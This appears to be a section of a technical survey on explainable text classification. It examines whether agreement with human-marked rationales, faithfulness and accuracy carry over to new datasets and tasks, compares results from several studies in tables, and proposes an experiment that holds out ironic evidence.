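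## Whether agreement carries over to unseen data and patterns

People can mark evidence in only a small share of the texts a model will meet, so the marks need to have an effect beyond those texts. Researchers call all other data "unseen", but the word covers several situations. Suppose people have marked evidence in short film-review sentences such as "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", and marked only words that state a judgement directly:

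| What is unseen | Example |
|---|---|
| New text from the same source | Another film-review sentence: "The plot never comes together" |
| A new dataset for the same task | A restaurant review: "The menu lacks focus" |
| A kind of evidence that nobody marked | An ironic film review: "I will always treasure the closing credits" |
| A new task | Deciding whether a post is hateful |

Irony can belong in either of the last two rows. In a film review, it is evidence for a familiar label, but deciding whether a post is ironic is a separate task.

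Agreement, faithfulness and accuracy can each carry over without the others. For example, a classifier might correctly label the restaurant review as negative and highlight "lacks focus", but have relied on "menu". In that case, only faithfulness has failed to carry over. Many studies that report transfer measured only accuracy or faithfulness.

### Accuracy on new datasets

Joshi and colleagues ran the largest set of accuracy tests. Besides film reviews, they trained on e-SNLI's sentence pairs and tested on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. They also trained a network to find names in Reuters news stories (CoNLL-2003) and tested it on OntoNotes, which includes magazines, websites and telephone conversations. The table compares training without a penalty to training with an absolute-error penalty on gradient times input. The scores are F1 for sentence pairs and accuracy for the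 rest, with standard deviations over three runs. The last column divides each gain by its approximate standard error.

| Trained on | Tested on | No penalty | Penalty | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | −0.2 |
| SST | Product reviews | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 1.6 |
| SST | Restaurant reviews | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 |
| SST | Long film reviews | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 1.4 |
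| e-SNLI | e-SNLI | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| e-SNLI | MNLI | 46.2 ± 4.4 | 52.4 ± 4.5 | 1.7 |
| CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL-2003 | 77.2 ± 0.2 | 78.3 ± 0.8 | 2.3 |
| CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | 20.8 ± 0.4 | 21.7 ± 0.3 | 3.2 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the penalty has little effect on familiar data but can produce large gains on new data. The average gains for reviews and sentence pairs are consistent with this, but the two largest, on long film reviews and MNLI, are among the least certain, at less than two standard errors each. Ferreira and colleagues found a smaller gain on long film reviews with 15 runs. The best-supported gain on new data, on OntoNotes, is under one point and leaves accuracy at 22%. For sentence pairs, the gain on familiar data is better supported than the gain on MNLI.

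The rule that a hate-speech classifier should ignore the names of groups also carried over with one of five distance measures, the ranking loss. When Joshi and colleagues tested their classifiers on posts from another forum, Gab, the ranking loss cut the summed gaps in false-alarm rates from 1.09 to 0.59 and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%. Both changes are about three standard errors or more. The other four measures again increased the gaps, even though such a rule should transfer well because the names of groups are much the same on every forum.

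### Edited texts and single skills

A new dataset mostly contains familiar patterns in a new setting. Contrast sets and functional tests show in more detail which patterns a model handles.

The strictest score on contrast sets is consistency, the share of examples for which the model gets every version right. The penalty's 7.6-point gain on the edited IMDb reviews is about 2.6 standard errors. For sentence pairs, accuracy on the edited versions rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%. The network therefore became little better at following a change of meaning from one version to the next.

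The functional tests for sentiment use artificial sentences about air travel and include 17 separate checks. The failure rates in per cent for six of them show how much an average can conceal:

| What the test changes | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a negative statement positive | 59.7 ± 9.5 | 37.5 ± 10.4 |
| Turns a positive statement negative | 5.2 ± 2.8 | 4.5 ± 3.1 |
| The same, with distracting text | 32.2 ± 14.7 | 35.0 ± 16.5 |
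| Adds words that weaken a judgement | 23.9 ± 7.2 | 27.4 ± 6.0 |
| Adds two typing errors | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 4.3 ± 0.5 |
| Replaces people's names | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.5 |

The penalty helped a lot when a negation made a negative statement positive. It did not help when a positive statement became negative alongside distracting text, though results varied too much between runs to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

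Joshi and colleagues combine the tests by rescaling each one so that the best classifier scores 0 and the worst scores 1, then averaging the results. This makes very small differences count. If we rescale among the seven versions in their detailed table, the 22-point improvement on the first test lowers the rescaled score for that test by 0.86, while the 0.4-point rise on names raises the score for that test by 0.34. A classifier's average can therefore improve while one skill gets worse, or get worse because of changes that no user would notice.

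The functional tests come closer than a new dataset to testing a new kind of evidence, but nobody had removed negation from the SST marks, so it may not have been new to the classifier. The tests also count how often the classifier predicts the wrong label, so they don't show which words it would highlight in "The flight was not bad".

### Faithfulness on new datasets and tasks

To test whether faithfulness carries over, Chan and colleagues trained UNIREX on SST and applied it unchanged to two other review datasets and three new tasks: detecting hate speech, offensive language and irony. The table compares the version with a separate extractor to a predictor trained with the same faithfulness losses on randomly chosen words. The task score is accuracy for reviews and F1 for the new tasks.

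| Test data | Comprehensiveness, UNIREX | Comprehensiveness, random words | Sufficiency, UNIREX | Sufficiency, random words | Task score, UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 93.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 92.4 |
| Product reviews | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 89.4 |
| Hate speech | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 10.4 |
| Offensive language | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 35.5 |
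| Irony | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 32.0 |

A classifier trained on sentiment is poor at detecting hate speech, scoring only 10.4, but its explanations can still be faithful. For example, it may call a post negative because of the word "disgusting", and the extractor may highlight that word. The highlight then correctly explains the prediction, even though the prediction is about sentiment rather than hate speech.

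Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can generalise across datasets and tasks, and describe scores on the new tasks as similar to those on sentiment. This holds for sufficiency, where lower is better. The highlighted words alone nearly preserved the prediction on every dataset, and random words did much worse. But comprehensiveness, which measures how much the classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted words are deleted, fell to about half its SST value on the new tasks. On hate speech it was only 0.02 above the other system's figure for random words, well within the variation between runs.

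The paper also describes this version as the only method whose comprehensiveness score is always higher than its sufficiency score. But in the paper's results, the version with a shared encoder also always scores higher on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency, though by small margins on the new tasks.

Chan and colleagues did not measure agreement on these five datasets. The extractor used on the new tasks had learned from people who were justifying sentiment, so there is no particular reason to expect it to highlight what makes a post hateful.

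### Agreement on new text and new datasets

There is good evidence that agreement carries over to new text from the same source. The crowd workers who preferred Strout and colleagues' supervised network judged reviews that neither network had trained on. The two networks ranked the same sentence first for only 19% of the reviews, and for a third of the reviews their top three sentences did not overlap.

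Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement on new datasets directly. They trained on SST and tested on the long film reviews from 2007 and on 50 short reviews of businesses from Yelp. The scores are again the chance, in per cent, that a marked word outranks an unmarked one. Each row uses the attribution method named in the second column:

| Training | Attribution method | SST | Short business reviews | Long film reviews |
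|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 51.9 | 70.0 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Constraint on top-layer attention | Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Labels only | Rollout | 27.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Constraint on rollout | Rollout | 89.1 | 69.4 | 62.8 |

With the ordinary attention penalty, agreement carried over to unseen data, but the gain shrank from 43 points on SST to 18 on business reviews and 5 on long film reviews. The constraint, which forces attention much closer to the SST marks, left agreement on long film reviews slightly lower than training on labels alone did.

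SST and the long reviews are both about films, while the business reviews are not, so subject matter can't explain this pattern. Length may matter, since the average text has about 25 tokens in SST, 84 in the business reviews and 786 in the long film reviews. The marking also differs. In SST a heuristic marks nearly half the words, while the annotators of the long reviews marked a few phrases and were free to skip others. A network that has learned SST's way of marking may score lower on the long reviews because it highlights words that a reader would accept but the annotators skipped.

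Ferreira and colleagues annotated five business reviews by hand, gave them to a Llama 3 model as examples, and corrected the model's marks for the other 50 where necessary. People who correct a draft may leave marks they would not have made themselves, so scores on these reviews partly measure agreement with Llama.

Gradient times input offers a check on whether the network used different evidence on the new data, because neither the attention penalty nor the rollout constraint acted on it. The attention penalty did not raise gradient times input's agreement on either new dataset (50.7 with the penalty and 51.5 without it on business reviews, and 58.1 in both cases on long reviews). The attention maps looked more human on unfamiliar text, but this measure gives no sign that the network relied more on the marked words. The rollout constraint, which changed most of the network, raised the same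 agreement by 17 points on SST and 7 on business reviews, but only 1 on long film reviews.

For written reasons, the human ratings that Yang and colleagues collected also came from new datasets.

### Carrying over the use of marks

*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* transfers a way of using human marks from beer reviews to hotel reviews. People still have to mark examples for each new task, so the result does not show that agreement carries over to new tasks.

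According to the paper, human marks make poor targets for attention because they treat every marked word as equally important, differ between annotators, and are not tailored to a particular network. To measure the benefit of better targets, the researchers trained a network on a large set of labelled hotel reviews and used its attention to guide a second network that had only a small labelled set. The second network reached an average accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 85.2% when human marks guided it directly.

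Someone with few labels can't train the first network, so the method learns to estimate its attention from marks:

1. A classifier trains on beer reviews, with between 30,000 and 43,000 labelled examples for each of three aspects. Its attention becomes the target.
2. The extractor of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola marks rationales in the same reviews. No person marks any of them.
3. A converter learns to predict the attention from the text and the rationale. Further losses make the internal representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, using unlabelled hotel reviews.
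4. People mark 200 labelled hotel reviews for one aspect, such as cleanliness. The converter turns their marks into attention, and a new classifier trains on the labels and this attention together.

If *a* is the classifier's attention and *â* is the converter's estimate, the loss in step 3 is

max(0, 1 − cos(*a*, *â*) − 0.1)

where cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The loss is therefore zero once the cosine reaches 0.9.

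This reduced classification errors on hotel reviews by over 15% on average compared with the best alternative. The converter seems to have learned general rules about marked passages, such as giving their nouns and adjectives more weight than words like "the".

None of this tests whether a model can predict what people would mark in hotel reviews. Strout and colleagues point out that the paper evaluated its attention by measuring the distance to the well-trained network's attention, not by asking people. The method gains accuracy by departing from the human marks.

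### Holding out a kind of evidence

None of these experiments leaves one kind of evidence out of the annotations and then checks whether the model highlights it. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) partly does this by transferring rationales between the text and images of tweets. It compares the text rationales with human annotations, and people also judged whether a sample of 20 text and 20 image rationales helped them identify the class. But text and images can give the same reason for a label, as the words "bridge collapsed" and a photograph of a collapsed bridge do. Irony would be a harder test, because the literal words of an ironic review point to the wrong label.

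Extractors may have trouble with irony. Pretraining helps an extractor generalise from "dull" to "tedious", but "treasure" resembles words that people mark in *positive* reviews. Pruthi and colleagues' tagger, which uses separate weights for each label, would probably learn that such words are unlikely evidence for "negative" and miss a sentence that uses them ironically. However, a large pretrained model may recognise irony without help.

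An experiment could settle this for sentiment as follows:

1. Annotators mark all the evidence in a set of reviews and sort each mark by kind: direct judgement, negation, comparison, irony, or reported fact such as "half the audience left".
2. One system trains with marks of every kind, and another with every kind except irony. A third trains on labels alone, and a fourth on random marks. All four have the same labels, and the three with marks have the same number of marked words.
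3. On new reviews, the researchers measure how often ironic evidence outranks unmarked words, leaving the other kinds of evidence out of the comparison.
4. They repeat the experiment with each kind of evidence held out in turn, over enough runs to estimate the variation.

The second step needs care. If an ironic phrase stays in a marked training review without its mark, the usual loss treats it as irrelevant, and the extractor learns *not* to highlight irony. To make irony truly unseen, the loss has to skip those words:

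*L*<sub>agree</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *m<sub>t</sub>* · ℓ(*r<sub>t</sub>*, *r̂<sub>t</sub>*)

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the human mark on word *t*, *r̂<sub>t</sub>* is the extractor's score, ℓ is the error between them, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is 0 for held-out evidence and 1 for everything else. A version without this correction would be worth running too, because it matches what happens when a project tells annotators to mark only sentiment words.

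Write *A<sub>k</sub>* for agreement on evidence of kind *k*. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

*T<sub>k</sub>* = ( *A<sub>k</sub>*(other kinds marked) − *A<sub>k</sub>*(no marks) ) / ( *A<sub>k</sub>*(all kinds marked) − *A<sub>k</sub>*(no marks) )

A value of 1 means that marking other kinds of evidence worked as well as marking this one, and a negative value means that it reduced agreement. If agreement on irony were 52 without marks, 55 with only the other kinds marked and 82 with everything marked, *T* would be 3/30, or 0.1. The score is meaningful only if the denominator is clearly above zero. If annotators can't agree on which words are ironic, marking irony may not help.

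An overall agreement score would miss a failure like this. Here are invented figures for the share of human-marked words that an extractor finds:

| Kind of evidence | Share of all marked words | Found, every kind marked in training | Found, irony held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgements | 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Negation and comparison | 15% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Irony | 5% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| All | 100% | 0.83 | 0.80 |

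The extractor has lost six-sevenths of the ironic evidence it could have found, but the overall score has dropped by only three points. The failure would be just as hard to see in the score on a new dataset with the same mix of evidence, and harder to see on one with less irony. The agreement scores on business reviews could obscure a similar failure, since they don't separate kinds of evidence.

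The experiment should also report accuracy and faithfulness on the ironic reviews. An extractor might highlight the remark about the closing credits while the classifier predicts "positive", or the classifier might get the label right from a dull plot summary elsewhere in the review. These failures would need a different remedy from the one for an extractor that overlooks irony.

The same design would work for rules. People could approve or reject rules about single words, and researchers could then test whether a model fitted to those verdicts predicts how the same people judge rules that contain a negation.

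It would be easier to start with the functional tests. Their sentences come from templates, so a program can mark the negation automatically. Researchers could remove the marks on negated phrases from SST, train as before, and score both the model's highlights and its labels on the test sentences. Templates can't easily produce convincing irony, so irony would still need human annotators.
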